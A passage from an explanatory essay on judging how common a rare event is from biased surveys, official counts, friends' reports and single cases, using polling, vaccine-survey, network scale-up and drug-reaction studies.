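The website's million answers are worth about 100 random ones. The Literary Digest's cards were worth about six.

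Even in a random sample, ρ is not exactly zero, because a few too many victims may be included by luck. But its typical size is about 1/√N, or 0.0001 in a country of 100 million. Because it shrinks as the population grows, the size of the country doesn't matter to a statistics office that draws a random sample. If ρ comes from people's habits instead, there is no reason for it to shrink, so population size matters. Meng shows that the error is then ρ × √(N − 1) times the standard error of a random sample of the same size. With ρ at 0.01, the error is about one standard error in a town of 10,000 people and 100 standard errors in a country of 100 million.

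Meng's main example is the 2016 US presidential election. He roughly guessed that the polls from the last weeks of the campaign together covered up to 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people. By comparing a large survey with the election results, he estimated that the correlation between supporting Donald Trump and telling a pollster so was about −0.005. With f at 0.01 and σ at about 0.5, the error is −0.005 × 9.95 × 0.5, so the polls would understate Trump's share by 2.5 points. The effective sample size is about 400. A poll's margin of error is roughly two standard errors, which for a close race is about 1/√n. That is 5 points for 400 people, but less than 0.1 points for a random sample of 2.3 million. A small difference in response rates could produce the error, such as 0.95% of Trump's supporters answering a poll and 1.05% of everyone else.

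This is more an illustration than a measurement of how the 2016 polls performed. The −0.005 describes raw answers, but pollsters normally weight theirs, counting some people more heavily so that the sample matches the population in age, education and so on. Weighting often helps, though Meng doubts it can ever bring ρ as low as random selection does. No one can calculate ρ from the data alone, because R is 1 for everybody in the data, and Meng could calculate it only because the election later showed the actual vote shares.

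### The vaccine surveys

COVID vaccination gave researchers another chance to check surveys against the truth, because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was counting first doses. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, compared its count with three surveys of American adults:

| Survey | Answers | Overestimate by mid-May 2021 |
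|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | about 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | about 75,000 a wave | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | about 1,000 a wave | 4.2 points |

The smallest survey, by Ipsos, was the most accurate. Ipsos recruits its panel by post from a list of addresses and lends tablets to people who have no internet access at home. The Facebook survey invited a random sample of the site's active users, but those users are not a random sample of adults, and neither are the ones who answer surveys. In April 2021 the Facebook survey's effective sample size was below 10. By Meng's formula, a correlation of about 0.01 is enough to explain an error of 17 percentage points when a survey reaches one adult in a thousand.

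Education explains part of the overestimate. People with no more than a high-school education were less likely to have had a dose, and they made up 39% of adults but only 21% of the Facebook sample, even after weighting. Education can't explain all of it, since the Census survey did weight by education and was still 14 points too high.

Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), who designed the Facebook survey, replied to an earlier draft of this work in *Big data, big problems*. They agreed that their survey overestimated vaccination, but they had built it to detect changes quickly and to compare places. If the same sorts of people answer every week, subtracting one week's estimate from another's removes much of the error, because it is present in both. Comparisons between states work similarly.

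By early May, the rank correlation between the survey's ordering of the states and the CDC's was 0.8, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It had been much lower in late March, but the states' vaccination rates were then so similar that a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to rank them as well as the survey did. In the earliest weeks it would have needed more than 70,000. For ranking states, the survey was as useful as a random sample of thousands of people a week, even though it was less useful than a random sample of ten for estimating the national rate.

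The argument is weaker on the size of changes. Bradley and colleagues had written in their draft that the two big surveys "significantly overestimate the slope" of vaccination over time. Reinhart and Tibshirani's own simplified model shows how this can happen even if nobody's willingness to answer changes. In the model, half of the population is keen on vaccines, and the other half is half as likely to have had a dose and a quarter as likely to answer the survey. The keen half then supplies 80% of the answers, and the survey's estimate is always 1.2 times the truth. The survey shows 36% when the true rate is 30%, and 72% when the true rate is 60%. The error doubles from 6 points to 12, so the survey shows a rise of 36 points when the true rise is 30.

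So the error can change even when the pattern of response stays steady. In this model, the error grows with the quantity being measured, which makes the estimated direction of change right but the estimated speed wrong. If the pattern of response changes, even the direction may be wrong, which a later section covers.

*Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2023) compares how accurately the Facebook survey measured levels and changes. The survey's median effective size was 15 for the national vaccination rate in a given week, about 10,000 for the change from one week to the next, and about 2,000 for the gap between men and women. These results strongly support Reinhart and Tibshirani, but the figure of 10,000 does not rule out a large error over a longer period. It reflects a median error of 0.7 points in the weekly change,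 about what one would expect from comparing two random samples of 10,000. Random errors of that size would mostly cancel over time, but if they were in the same direction every week, they would add up to about 10 points over the 14 weeks of the study.

Yang and colleagues also looked at India, where the Facebook survey was typically 39 points too high. A much smaller telephone survey that used random sampling was 16 points too high, so its roughly 2,700 answers were about as accurate as nine from a true random sample. A survey that selects people at random can still give a poor result if those who answer are unusual.

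### Rare events and wrong answers

Meng's identity assumes that people answer truthfully. Reinhart and Tibshirani imagine an interviewer so intimidating that everyone claims to have had the vaccine. The survey would then show 100% vaccination even if the sample were perfectly random.

In the fraud country, suppose the statistics office asks 1,000 random adults whether they lost money to the fake bank caller last year, and eight say yes. If all the answers are accurate, each yes is 100 times as probable under the common hypothesis, and each no is about 1% less probable. The likelihood ratio is

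(0.01/0.0001)⁸ × (0.99/0.9999)⁹⁹² ≈ 5 × 10¹¹

That is 500 billion to one in favour of the common hypothesis, which would settle the matter for almost anyone.

Now suppose that 0.5% of the people who weren't victims say yes anyway. They may have misheard the question, or remembered a different fraud or one from three years ago, or pressed the wrong key. Under the common hypothesis, the office should now expect 1.495% of people to say yes, or about 15 in 1,000. Under the rare hypothesis it should expect 0.51%, or about five. Eight is closer to five, and the ratio is

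(0.01495/0.0050995)⁸ × (0.98505/0.9949005)⁹⁹² ≈ 0.28

The same eight answers now favour the *rare* hypothesis. The woman who began at 20% for the common hypothesis should drop to about 7%.

She probably doesn't know how many people answer wrongly. If she is 99% sure that nobody does, and gives the 0.5% error rate a 1% chance, the ratio falls from 500 billion to about 160. If she thinks the two possibilities are equally likely, the ratio is only about 1.9.

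Surveys tend to overestimate rare events because almost no respondents have experienced them, so almost every wrong answer is a false yes. If the true rate is 0.01%, a sample of 1,000 contains an average of 0.1 victims. Even if every victim denied it out of embarrassment, the survey would lose an average of only 0.1 yes answers, while a 0.5% error rate would add about five false ones. The same error rate would barely change the estimate for something half the population has done.

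A larger sample doesn't solve the problem unless somebody knows the error rate. Even if the office questions a million people, a country where the fraud is common and 0.5% of non-victims wrongly say yes can produce the same share of yes answers as a country where the fraud is rare and 1.5% of non-victims wrongly say yes.

American researchers have argued for decades about whether false answers inflate survey estimates of defensive gun use. *Defensive Gun Uses*, a paper about a national telephone survey, gives estimates of how often civilians use a gun against an attacker, ranging from 108,000 times a year in the government's crime survey to 2.5 million in smaller telephone surveys. The higher figure is a little over 1% of the adult population at the time, so a false-yes rate of about 1% could account for nearly all of it. David Hemenway made this argument in a paper summarised in the Harvard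 Injury Control Research Center's *Gun Threats and Self-Defense Gun Use*. His paper also checked the claim of millions of uses against other evidence and rejected it. Kleck and Gertz (1997), whose survey had produced the 2.5 million, replied that Hemenway had not offered "a scintilla of credible supporting evidence" that so many people had answered falsely. The arithmetic shows only that false answers could explain the high estimate, and finding out whether they do requires measuring how often people answer wrongly.

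One way to detect false survey answers is to ask about things that almost certainly never happened. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, did this with 11,114 Americans in an opt-in survey, which people sign up for themselves, often for a small reward. Of these respondents, 10% said they had visited the International Space Station, 9% said they had received payments in 2023 from a government agency that closed in 1920, and 6% said they used a social network that Mercer's team had made up. Altogether, 18% said yes to at least one of four such questions.

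People in random samples answer far more carefully than opt-in respondents, but perhaps not carefully enough for the fraud question. Mercer cites an earlier study in which 8% of opt-in respondents said yes to at least 10 of 16 questions, many of them about uncommon things. In panels recruited by random sampling, between 1% and 2% did. Almost nobody could truthfully say yes that often, and people who do would presumably also say yes to a question about bank fraud. Even 1% is twice the error rate that was enough to reverse the evidence in the fraud example.

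Surveys are therefore weak evidence about rare things, and it's best to be suspicious of any estimate no larger than a plausible rate of wrong answers. Fixing this can take little work, though, because only the people who said yes need checking. If all eight can produce a bank statement showing the payment, this rules out false answers and the ratio returns to about 5 × 10¹¹. The office could also ask about an invented fraud alongside the real one and see how many people claim to have fallen for the invented one.

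### Official counts

Police records and vaccination registers don't rely on a sample. They aim to include every case, but a case has to get through two stages first:

official count = cases × share that people report × share of reports that officials record

Suppose the police in the country from the fraud example recorded 8,000 cases last year. If the fraud is rare, 80% of cases got through both stages, and if it is common, 0.8% did. To judge which is more likely, the reader needs to know something about how reporting works. If banks refund only customers who have gone to the police, it would be strange for more than 99% of cases to go missing, so the count suggests the fraud is rare. If victims feel foolish and the police have no separate category for this fraud, it would be strange for 80% of cases to be recorded, so the count suggests the fraud is common.

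A count of 80,000 would be much more informative. Under the rare hypothesis there were only 10,000 cases to report, so the police would have had to record each one eight times or accept a great many false reports. If officials check what they record, the true number is at least as high as the official count, and it could be much higher.

Even good registers have gaps and delays. Meng mentions US unemployment insurance records, which cover more than 90% of the workforce but leave out federal employers. Late reports from the states delayed the CDC's vaccination count, so Bradley and colleagues repeated their analysis on the assumption that the count was wrong by 5% or 10%. Changes in police practice can also raise or lower a crime count when crime hasn't changed, as with the robbery figures for England and Wales. For some kinds of event, researchers have used news reports to compile fuller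 lists than the official one, as a later section describes.

Some official files cover most of a population, including the people to whom nothing happened. Meng began his work after an agency asked whether such a file, covering 80% of a population, deserves more trust than a small survey. His identity gives a way to compare them. If a survey contacts 1% of the population and 60% of those people answer, the fraction of the population in its data, f, is 0.006. The factor √((1 − f)/f) is then 12.9 for the survey and 0.5 for the file. The file is more accurate unless its data defect correlation is more than about 26 times the survey's. If the file covers only half the population, that threshold falls to about 13 times. Records from banks that hold 80% of the country's accounts would probably beat any survey on the fraud question, as long as the banks can recognise the fraud.

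### Surveys in 2025 and 2026

Fewer people answer surveys than before. The Current Population Survey, which the US government uses to calculate the unemployment rate, had a response rate of 79% in September 2020. The rate had dropped below 70% by 2024, and it fell by almost 5 points between September and November 2025, around a government shutdown, according to the Atlanta Fed's *More than missing data* (2026). Brookings' *Why did people stop responding to federal economic surveys?* gives the November figure as 64%, the lowest in recent history. Congress's auditors, the GAO, warn in *Stakeholders Said Jobs Report Generally Meets Their Needs* (2026) that falling response rates put the quality of the jobs data at risk, although the experts they consulted said the data still generally serve their purpose. Private surveys get far lower response rates. In one survey by the Pew Research Center,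 which recruits its panel by random sampling, the rate was 3% after allowing for everyone who had declined to join or had dropped out.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that response rates are a poor guide to bias. Under Meng's identity, bias depends on whether the people who answer differ from the rest in the thing the survey measures. If fraud victims are 20% more likely than other people to take part, a true rate of 1% will look like 1.2%, whether the response rate is 60% or 3%. An error of that size would matter in a close election, but it makes little difference to someone trying to tell whether the rate is 1% or 0.01%.

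Enns and Marshall (2026), in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic*, go further and argue that researchers should stop treating random selection as a sign of accuracy. They work for Verasight, a firm that sells both random and opt-in surveys, so they have an interest in the answer. The Indian telephone survey supports their argument. Still, according to the studies listed by Langer Research (2026), opt-in surveys have additional problems that weighting doesn't reliably fix. Pew Research Center takes a middle position in its *Q&A* from May 2026. It says opt-in polls can do about as well as random samples on a question such as whether adults approve of the president, but give inaccurate results for young adults and rare behaviour.

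In 2025, the UK's Bible Society published *The Quiet Revival*, which used opt-in surveys by the pollster YouGov to argue that churchgoing was growing, especially among the young. NatCen's *No revival in sight* recounts that YouGov later said some of the answers appeared to be fraudulent. The society retracted the report in March 2026. The British Social Attitudes survey, which samples at random, had found no such growth. In its figures, quoted by Pew, the share of people aged 18 to 34 who were Christian churchgoers was 8% in 2018 and 6% in 2024. Religion News Service's *UK's Bible Society on the defensive after retracting report on revival* (2026) reports that the social scientist David Voas told reporters experts had been warning the society about bogus respondents for most of a year.

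Pollsters can remove some of these people. In Mercer's survey, 7% of respondents said yes to at least 10 of 15 ordinary yes-or-no questions. Dropping everyone who failed a trap question reduced that share to 1%. Keeping only those whose names and addresses matched a voter list instead raised it to 12%, because the people who refused to give their details were mostly genuine.

Machine-written answers are a newer worry. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a survey-taking AI program that passed 99.8% of the checks meant to catch it. That shows such programs can work, but not that they are common. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing one survey is very different from keeping up a believable account on a commercial panel for months, which Westwood had not tested. They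 also want researchers to distinguish such programs from people who ask a chatbot to help with the wording. That help seems widespread. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, a review of the evidence, puts reported use at nearly a third in online piecework that involves a lot of writing. Help with wording probably has little effect on answers to a yes-or-no question about fraud.

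The best attempt to count fully automated answers was led by Andrew Gordon of Prolific, a company that supplies survey respondents and so has an interest in the result. The researchers looked at about 4,800 responses from 12 firms and found that under 1% were likely to be machine-written. On a 13th platform, Amazon's Mechanical Turk, the share was about 16%. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports that Prolific paid for the study and built the detector, which outsiders can't test. The study dates from April, and Gordon said that things were changing too fast to predict even a couple of months ahead. The share can be much higher with other recruiting methods. NORC's *Fraudulent respondents and bots in nonprobability surveys* (2026) cites a study in which bots produced over 95% of the responses recruited through Twitter.

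Random-sample panels have some protection against cheating because it earns little. In Pew's *Q&A*, Courtney Kennedy, who oversees its methods, calculates that someone with five fake accounts on opt-in sites, using AI to complete 200 surveys a day on each account at $1 a survey, could in theory make $30,000 a month. Nobody can volunteer for Pew's panel, and each member has one account and gets fewer than two surveys a month, so a member who let an AI answer them all would earn about $22.

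## Reading personal experience and single reported cases

A statistics office can turn answers into a rate because it knows how many people it asked. A woman thinking about her own friends can do much the same, because she can roughly count the people she knows. If she knows 500 people and has heard of one fraud victim among them, the other 499 were not victims as far as she knows. The stranger's five links leave out people who were not victims. But her friends are not a random sample, and they don't tell her everything.

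### How many people a person knows

Hardly anyone can say offhand how many people they know, so researchers work it out indirectly. McCormick, Salganik and Zheng, in *How Many People Do You Know?*, count two people as knowing each other if they recognise each other by sight or name, could get in touch, and have had some contact in the past two years. Interviewers then ask about groups whose size is on record. About 3.6 million women in the United States gave birth in a year, out of about 300 million people. Someone who knows three of those women therefore knows about

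(3 / 3.6 million) × 300 million = 250 people

if her acquaintances are typical of the country. One such question gives only a rough answer. For someone who really knows 750 people, the standard error is about 250. Adding questions about twins, diabetics and people called Michael cuts it to about 100.

The choice of groups matters, because a woman of 30 knows more new mothers than a man of 80 does. McCormick and colleagues recommend asking about first names, since people nearly always know their acquaintances' first names. The people with those names should also match the population in age and sex. If women under 30 are 20% of the population, they should be 20% of the people with the chosen names.

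Zheng, Salganik and Gelman (2006), in *How Many People Do You Know in Prison?*, put the average number of people an American knows at about 750. *Size estimation of key populations and ‘bridge populations’*, a study in Ukraine, estimated an average of only 206, and individual estimates ranged from 0 to 1,261. It also tested its method on 23 groups of known size and got only ten about right. After the researchers dropped the groups that fitted badly, the average rose to 239. A figure of 500 for the woman in the example is therefore plausible, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

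### Hearing of four victims, one or none

If the fraud is common, about five of her 500 acquaintances should be victims. If it is rare, she should expect 0.05 victims, which means that about one person in 20 with a circle this size would know of a case. Suppose for now that she hears about every case, and that one friend's bad luck tells her nothing about the next friend's chances. The probability of exactly k cases when the expected number is λ is then close to λᵏe^(−λ)/k!, which statisticians call the Poisson distribution. Dividing its value for λ = 5 by its value for λ = 0.05 gives the likelihood ratio:

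ratio = 100ᵏ × e^(−4.95) = 100ᵏ / 141

Each victim multiplies the odds on the common hypothesis by 100, and the absence of any others divides them by 141. Hearing of four victims favours the common hypothesis by about 700,000 to 1. Hearing of one multiplies the odds by 0.7, which leaves them nearly unchanged. Hearing of none favours the rare hypothesis by 141 to 1, which would lower the woman's probability for the common hypothesis from 20% to about 0.2%.

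Finding one victim among 500 people slightly favours the rare hypothesis, whereas picking one person at random from the whole country and finding a victim favoured the common one by 100 to 1. One victim in 500 is too few for the common hypothesis, under which that result has a 3.4% chance, and too many for the rare one, under which it has a 4.8% chance. Since neither fits well, she should suspect that the true rate is somewhere in between. A rate of 0.2% would give exactly one victim 37% of the time.

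Hearing of no cases is also evidence, but it is easy to overlook because nothing draws attention to it. Its strength depends on how many cases a person would expect to hear about at a given rate. If the expected number is three, the chance of hearing of none is 5%, so hearing of none is strong evidence against that rate or any higher one. It does little to distinguish between lower rates. For example, hearing of no cases among 500 people favours a rate of 0.01% over one of 0.1% by only 1.6 to 1.

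Friends also keep things to themselves. *Thirty Years of The Network Scale-up Method* (Laga, Bao and Niu, 2021) cites interviews in which people with HIV said only 49% of their relatives knew they had it. Even diabetics, twins and widows reported that some people they knew were unaware of their status. Fraud victims who feel foolish may be at least as likely to keep quiet.

If half of all victims never tell her, she should expect to hear of 2.5 cases under the common hypothesis and 0.025 under the rare one. Hearing of none then favours the rare hypothesis by only about 12 to 1. If nine in ten keep quiet, the ratio falls to 1.6 to 1, so hearing of none is almost no evidence. The cases she does hear of become stronger evidence for the common hypothesis, because there are probably others she hasn't heard of. If half of victims keep quiet, hearing of exactly one case favours the common hypothesis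 by about 8 to 1.

### Friends resemble one another

These figures hold only if her acquaintances are defrauded independently, but fraud often spreads between people who know one another. Suppose a fraudster who gets into one victim's phone always uses the contact list to defraud three more people, so that victims come in groups of four who know one another. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the woman knows either all four members of a group or none. She should then expect 1.25 groups among her acquaintances under the common hypothesis and 0.0125 under the rare one. Four victims now count as one group, so the ratio falls from 700,000 to 29. Hearing of no victims favours the rare hypothesis by only 3.4 to 1.

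Real circles can be much more uneven than this. McCormick and colleagues report that when interviewers asked Americans how many men they knew in state or federal prison, the average answer was 1.0 but the variance was 8.0. If cases were independent and circles were equal in size, the variance would have matched the average, at about 1.0. Evidently some people know many prisoners and most know none. Zheng and colleagues modelled this by giving each respondent a separate propensity to know members of a group, drawn from a skewed distribution with a long tail.

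If fraud victims were as clustered as those prisoners, then under a model of this kind the chance of knowing no victims would be (1 + 7λ)^(−1/7), which is 96% under the rare hypothesis and still 60% under the common one. Each victim she hears of would multiply the odds of the common hypothesis by 3.75 instead of 100. The table gives the likelihood ratio for the common hypothesis against the rare one under three sets of assumptions.

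| Victims she hears of | Independent, all mentioned | Independent, half mentioned | Clustered like prisoners, all mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/141 | 1/12 | 1/1.6 |
| One | 0.7 | 8.4 | 2.3 |
| Four | 700,000 | 8 million | 120 |

The last column probably exaggerates the problem. Some of the spread in the prison answers arises because some people know more people than others, and the woman has already allowed for the size of her circle. A fraudster dialling numbers at random would also reach a wider range of people than the prison system does. Hearing of four victims is still good evidence in every column, but the value of hearing of none depends almost entirely on the assumptions.

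Counting more distant acquaintances doesn't necessarily give someone a more varied sample. *Segregation in Social Networks Based on Acquaintanceship and Trust* (DiPrete, Gelman and colleagues, 2011) used a 2006 national survey to compare Americans' close ties with their wider circles. Respondents perceived the two as about equally segregated, by race and in other ways. They also didn't always know things like an acquaintance's politics or family life.

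She can check for clustering directly. If her four victims have different banks, live in different towns and have never met, they are closer to the first column than the last. If they all belong to the same choir, it is safer to treat them as one or two cases.

Other people's personal experience needs more care, because they may be speaking up only because of what happened to their friends. If everyone in the country knows 500 people and the fraud is rare, about 4.9 million adults can still truthfully write online that they know a victim. Only about 25 adults would know four or more victims if cases are independent, but about 25,000 would if victims are as clustered as prisoners are. Any of them could write a post that was both true and alarming. The woman's own count doesn't have this problem, as long as she would have done the calculation whatever the result.

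### Pooling many people's circles

A researcher can get round the oddities of any one circle by asking many people about theirs. The idea goes back to the Mexico City earthquake of 1985, when researchers wanted to know how many people had died. As Laga and colleagues recount, one of them asked people around the city how many of the dead they had known. The method that grew out of this, the network scale-up method, adds up all the cases that respondents know of and divides by all the people they know:

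estimated cases = population × (cases known / people known)

*Generalizing the Network Scale-Up Method* (Feehan and Salganik, 2016) illustrates the method with drug use. If the respondents' acquaintances add up to 100,000, and 5,000 of these inject drugs, the estimate is that 5% of the whole population injects drugs.

The method's main advantage for rare events is that it covers many more people than the office interviews. If the statistics office asks 1,000 adults who each know 500 people, it learns about 500,000 acquaintances, though it will count some of them more than once. Respondents should know of about 5,000 victims if the fraud is common and 50 if it is rare. When the office asked 1,000 people only about themselves, it could expect 0.1 victims if the fraud was rare.

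The large denominator also reduces the effect of wrong answers. In a survey about people's own losses, a false yes from one respondent in 20 would make the rare fraud appear to affect 5% of people. If one in 20 instead wrongly reports a friend as a victim, that adds 50 false cases to the 50 real ones, and the estimate rises from 0.01% to 0.02%. Mistakes about friends may well be more common than mistakes about oneself, partly because people tend to overcount small groups, as Laga and colleagues report. But respondents would have to wrongly report about five victims each before a rare fraud looked common.

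The formula can still be badly biased, and Feehan and Salganik found a simple identity that shows how. Imagine asking everyone in the country which victims they know. If nobody names a person who was not a victim, then

total mentions = number of victims × average number of people who mention each victim

To find the number of victims, one should therefore divide the total mentions by how often an average victim gets mentioned. The basic formula divides instead by how many people an average *person* knows. This works if victims know as many people as everyone else does and if all their acquaintances are aware of the fraud. Otherwise,

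number of victims = basic estimate / (a × b)

where a is the size of a victim's circle relative to an average person's, and b is the share of a victim's acquaintances who know about the fraud and would say so. (A further factor comes in if the survey leaves out part of the population, such as children.) If victims know two thirds as many people as average and half of those people are aware of the fraud, the basic formula finds only a third of the victims.

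The identity also shows that if everyone has the same chance of being interviewed, unequal mixing makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. A pensioner who knows a dozen victims and a student who knows none will then balance out. Clustering can bias the estimate if the sample is also unrepresentative. Laga and colleagues mention a study that produced an unusually high estimate of HIV infection because everyone interviewed was in Florida.

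A random sample doesn't help if the victims are isolated, because fewer people know them. *Estimating and Correcting Degree Ratio Bias in the Network Scale-up Method* (Laga, Kunke and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that people with HIV and dialysis patients had social circles about two thirds of the average size. The direct remedy is to ask members of the group how many people they know. The paper proposes a cheaper one, which is to check whether respondents with large circles know disproportionately many members of the group. If they do, the members are probably well connected too. The researchers use groups of known size to turn this pattern into a correction. In a simulation, it removed 97% of the average error, although the simulated data came from the same kind of model that the correction assumes.

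Maltiel, Raftery and colleagues (2015) dealt with unequal mixing in *Estimating Population Size Using the Network Scale Up Method* by letting each respondent's chance of knowing a member of the group vary around the population average. This mainly makes the margin of error more realistic.

The usual correction for cases that friends never mention is to divide the estimate by b, the share of a person's acquaintances who know about their case. To estimate b, researchers in Curitiba, Brazil, asked heavy drug users how many people they knew with certain first names, and how many of those people knew about their drug use. A statistics office could do the same with fraud victims whose names it got from the banks. But victims who complained to their bank are probably more open than those who told nobody, and Feehan and Salganik warn that people tend to overestimate how much others know about them.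 Both errors would make b too high and the corrected estimate too low. Laga and colleagues knew of no study comparing the accuracy of the various ways to measure b, so published corrections deserve some caution. However, an error of a factor of two or three hardly matters for telling 1% from 0.01%.

### Asking voters about their friends

Elections are a good test of what people know about their acquaintances, because the result is known soon afterwards. In *Asking about social circles improves election predictions*, Galesic, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2018) added two questions to polls before the 2016 presidential election in the United States and the 2017 one in France. They asked respondents what percentage of their social contacts were likely to vote, and what percentage of those voters would choose each candidate. Social contacts meant adult friends, relatives, colleagues and other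 acquaintances with whom the respondent had communicated in the past month. Respondents also answered the usual questions about their own vote.

Bruine de Bruin, Galesic and colleagues (2022), in *Asking about Social Circles Improves Election Predictions Even with Many Political Parties*, repeated the test in the Netherlands and Sweden. The table shows the average gap between predicted and actual vote shares across candidates or parties.

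| Election and poll | Respondents | Error from own votes (points) | Error from friends' votes (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US 2016, GfK | 1,822 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| US 2016, University of Southern California (USC) | 2,229 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| France 2017, first round | 1,003 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| France 2017, second round | 1,003 | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| Netherlands 2017 | 2,230 | 1.45 | 1.26 |
| Sweden 2018 | 1,963 | 2.20 | 1.41 |

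The question about friends did better every time, though sometimes only slightly. In France it also predicted turnout much better. People's answers about themselves implied that 89.6% would cast a valid vote in the first round, their answers about friends implied 74.7%, and the true figure was 75.8%. Presumably people find it easier to admit that a friend won't vote than that they won't vote themselves.

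The American results are less impressive than the averages suggest. Hillary Clinton won the popular vote by 2.1 points. GfK's respondents gave her a lead of 3.0 points in their own votes and 6.5 in their friends' votes, so the friends question was less accurate on the margin between the main candidates. Its average error was lower largely because it was much more accurate on the minor candidates. In the USC poll, the friends question put Donald Trump ahead by 3.9 points, an error of 6.0 points, compared with 3.6 for the ordinary question.

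Galesic and colleagues also point out that the USC friends question was the only one of the four to predict that Trump would win the Electoral College. It gave the right winner in 77% of states, against 61% for the ordinary question. This could be partly luck, because a poll that leans too far towards Trump will show him winning more states, and he did win most of the close ones. It is harder to explain GfK's result this way, because its friends question leaned towards Clinton and still got nine of the 11 swing states right, against five for the ordinary question. But with an average of only 27 respondents per state, neither result is very reliable.

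In the Netherlands, the friends question gave far too high an estimate for the Labour Party, which won 5.7% of the vote. Respondents expected 14.0% of their friends to vote for it, while their answers about their own vote implied 10.2%. The party fell from 38 seats to nine, the worst collapse in the history of the Dutch parliament. Respondents may have remembered how their friends used to vote and not heard that they had changed their minds. The poll also took place more than a month before the election.

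The same research group tried again in the 2020 presidential election in the United States, with over 4,000 respondents. According to Nieman Lab's *Election polls are more accurate if they ask participants how others will* (2020), Joe Biden led by 3.7 points in the count at the time. Answers to the friends question had predicted a lead of 3.4 points, and answers to the ordinary question a lead of 9.3. But answers to the friends question also wrongly suggested that Trump would narrowly win the Electoral College.

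These studies also show how much clustering reduces the information a person's circle provides. If friends were like random strangers, asking each respondent about a few hundred of them would cut the standard error to a small fraction of what it is when respondents report only their own votes. In the GfK poll it fell only from 1.22 to 0.78 points for Clinton's share. A sample about 2.4 times as large would give the same reduction, so a whole circle provided little more information than two people. The gain was small because friends tend to vote alike, though respondents' guesses about their friends also add some noise. Just after the election, Trump voters said that 77% of the voters in their circles had also voted for him, when his national share was 46%. Clinton voters said that 68% of the voters in theirs had voted for her.

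One voter's impression of her friends is therefore a poor guide to a country, even if it is accurate. Averaging such impressions over a random sample of voters is useful because it includes the circles of both Trump and Clinton supporters. It can also work better than asking people about the country directly. When the USC poll asked who would win, respondents on average gave Clinton a 53% chance and Trump 43%, possibly because they had absorbed the media's forecasts. Similarly, in earlier work cited by Galesic and colleagues, people's estimates for their own circles, averaged over a national sample, came closer to the national figures than their estimates for the nation did. This gives some support to O'Callahan's view that personal experience deserves more weight than impressions from the media, but only when the experience of many people is pooled.

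### When one case is enough

Some claims can be settled by a single proven case, without a denominator. One case shows that a thing exists, as Aronson and Hauben argued, and it also refutes a claim that something never happens. Suppose a bank says that its new warning screen stops every payment to a fraudster. One customer who saw the screen and still paid a fraudster would disprove this, so the only question is whether the customer's report is accurate. A bank statement and a recording of the call would settle that. If the bank then weakened its claim to "almost every payment", the case would no longer refute it, because the new claim is about a rate.

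A single case can also show that one thing caused another, provided that the outcome hardly ever changes on its own. Glasziou, Chalmers and colleagues (2007), in *When are randomised trials unnecessary?*, describe a child who came to a clinic with a plastic bead stuck high in one nostril. At a nurse's suggestion, the mother closed the other nostril and blew into the child's mouth, and the bead came out. This took less than ten seconds. If the bead had been stuck for two hours, it had stayed put through 720 earlier periods of ten seconds. Glasziou and colleagues count those as half a success, to avoid dividing by zero, and compare the two rates:

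(1/1) / (0.5/720) = 1,440

They apply the same reasoning to a port-wine stain, a birthmark that doesn't fade by itself. If a stain has stayed the same for ten years and improves within three months of laser treatment, the ratio is (1/3) / (0.5/120), or 80, with time measured in months. As a rule of thumb, they suggest that an effect is very probably real if the ratio is above 10 and chance alone would produce the difference less than 1% of the time. They argue that a hidden difference between treated and untreated patients would have to be implausibly large to produce such a ratio. They admit that the threshold is a matter of judgement and needs more testing.

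The method fails for conditions that come and go. Someone whose migraine lifts an hour after they take a pill has learned little about the pill, because migraines also lift without treatment. The method also fails for modest effects. Glasziou and colleagues mention hormone replacement therapy and beta-carotene, where the ratios were only about 2 and studies without randomisation badly misled doctors.

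Even the bead case should count for somewhat less because doctors are more likely to write up successes than failures. If 1,440 parents tried a useless technique on beads that each had a 1 in 1,440 chance of coming out in those ten seconds, about one would succeed, and that might be the case everyone heard about. The next step was therefore to look at a series of patients. In the only series Glasziou and colleagues found, the technique worked for 15 of 19 children. Blowing could dislodge a bead, as the single case suggested, but that case could not have shown that the technique fails about a fifth of the time.

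A person can sometimes be sure what caused her own loss without knowing the national rate of such losses. If money sat untouched in her account for six years and then left during a phone call, she can be confident that the call was responsible. She can't conclude that such calls are common or becoming more common, because her own past is a poor baseline for a trend.

### What became of 47 anecdotes

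*Validity of anecdotal reports of suspected adverse drug reactions* (Venning, 1982) examined how often single reports are right about a cause. Venning searched four leading medical journals from 1963 and found 52 articles that were the first to link a drug to a particular side effect. Five were deliberate studies, and the other 47 were anecdotes, many of them about a single patient. Venning then checked textbooks, databases and British regulators' files to see how the suspicions had held up 18 years later.

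The usual summary is that 35 of the 47 anecdotes, or 74%, proved clearly correct. The number is accurate, but it combines two kinds of success:

| Type of report | Reports | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| Cause obvious from the type of reaction | 14 | 14 |
| Convincing for other reasons at the time | 14 | 14 |
| Needed further evidence | 19 | 7 |

Venning accepted the first 28 because of what the original reports contained, without requiring later research to confirm them. One of these drugs left the market before anyone could have confirmed its side effect. Only the 19 doubtful reports depended on later confirmation, and seven of them (37%) were confirmed. The 74% therefore doesn't mean that an unconvincing anecdote has a three in four chance of being true.

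Most of the convincing reports resemble the case of the bead in the nostril. Some patients collapsed immediately after a dose or reacted where the drug entered the body. In five reports, the doctors relied on the reaction returning when a patient took the drug again. Another report described five patients with Fanconi syndrome, a rare kidney disorder, who had all taken degraded tetracycline. Since both the disorder and the use of degraded tetracycline are unusual, coincidence was very unlikely.

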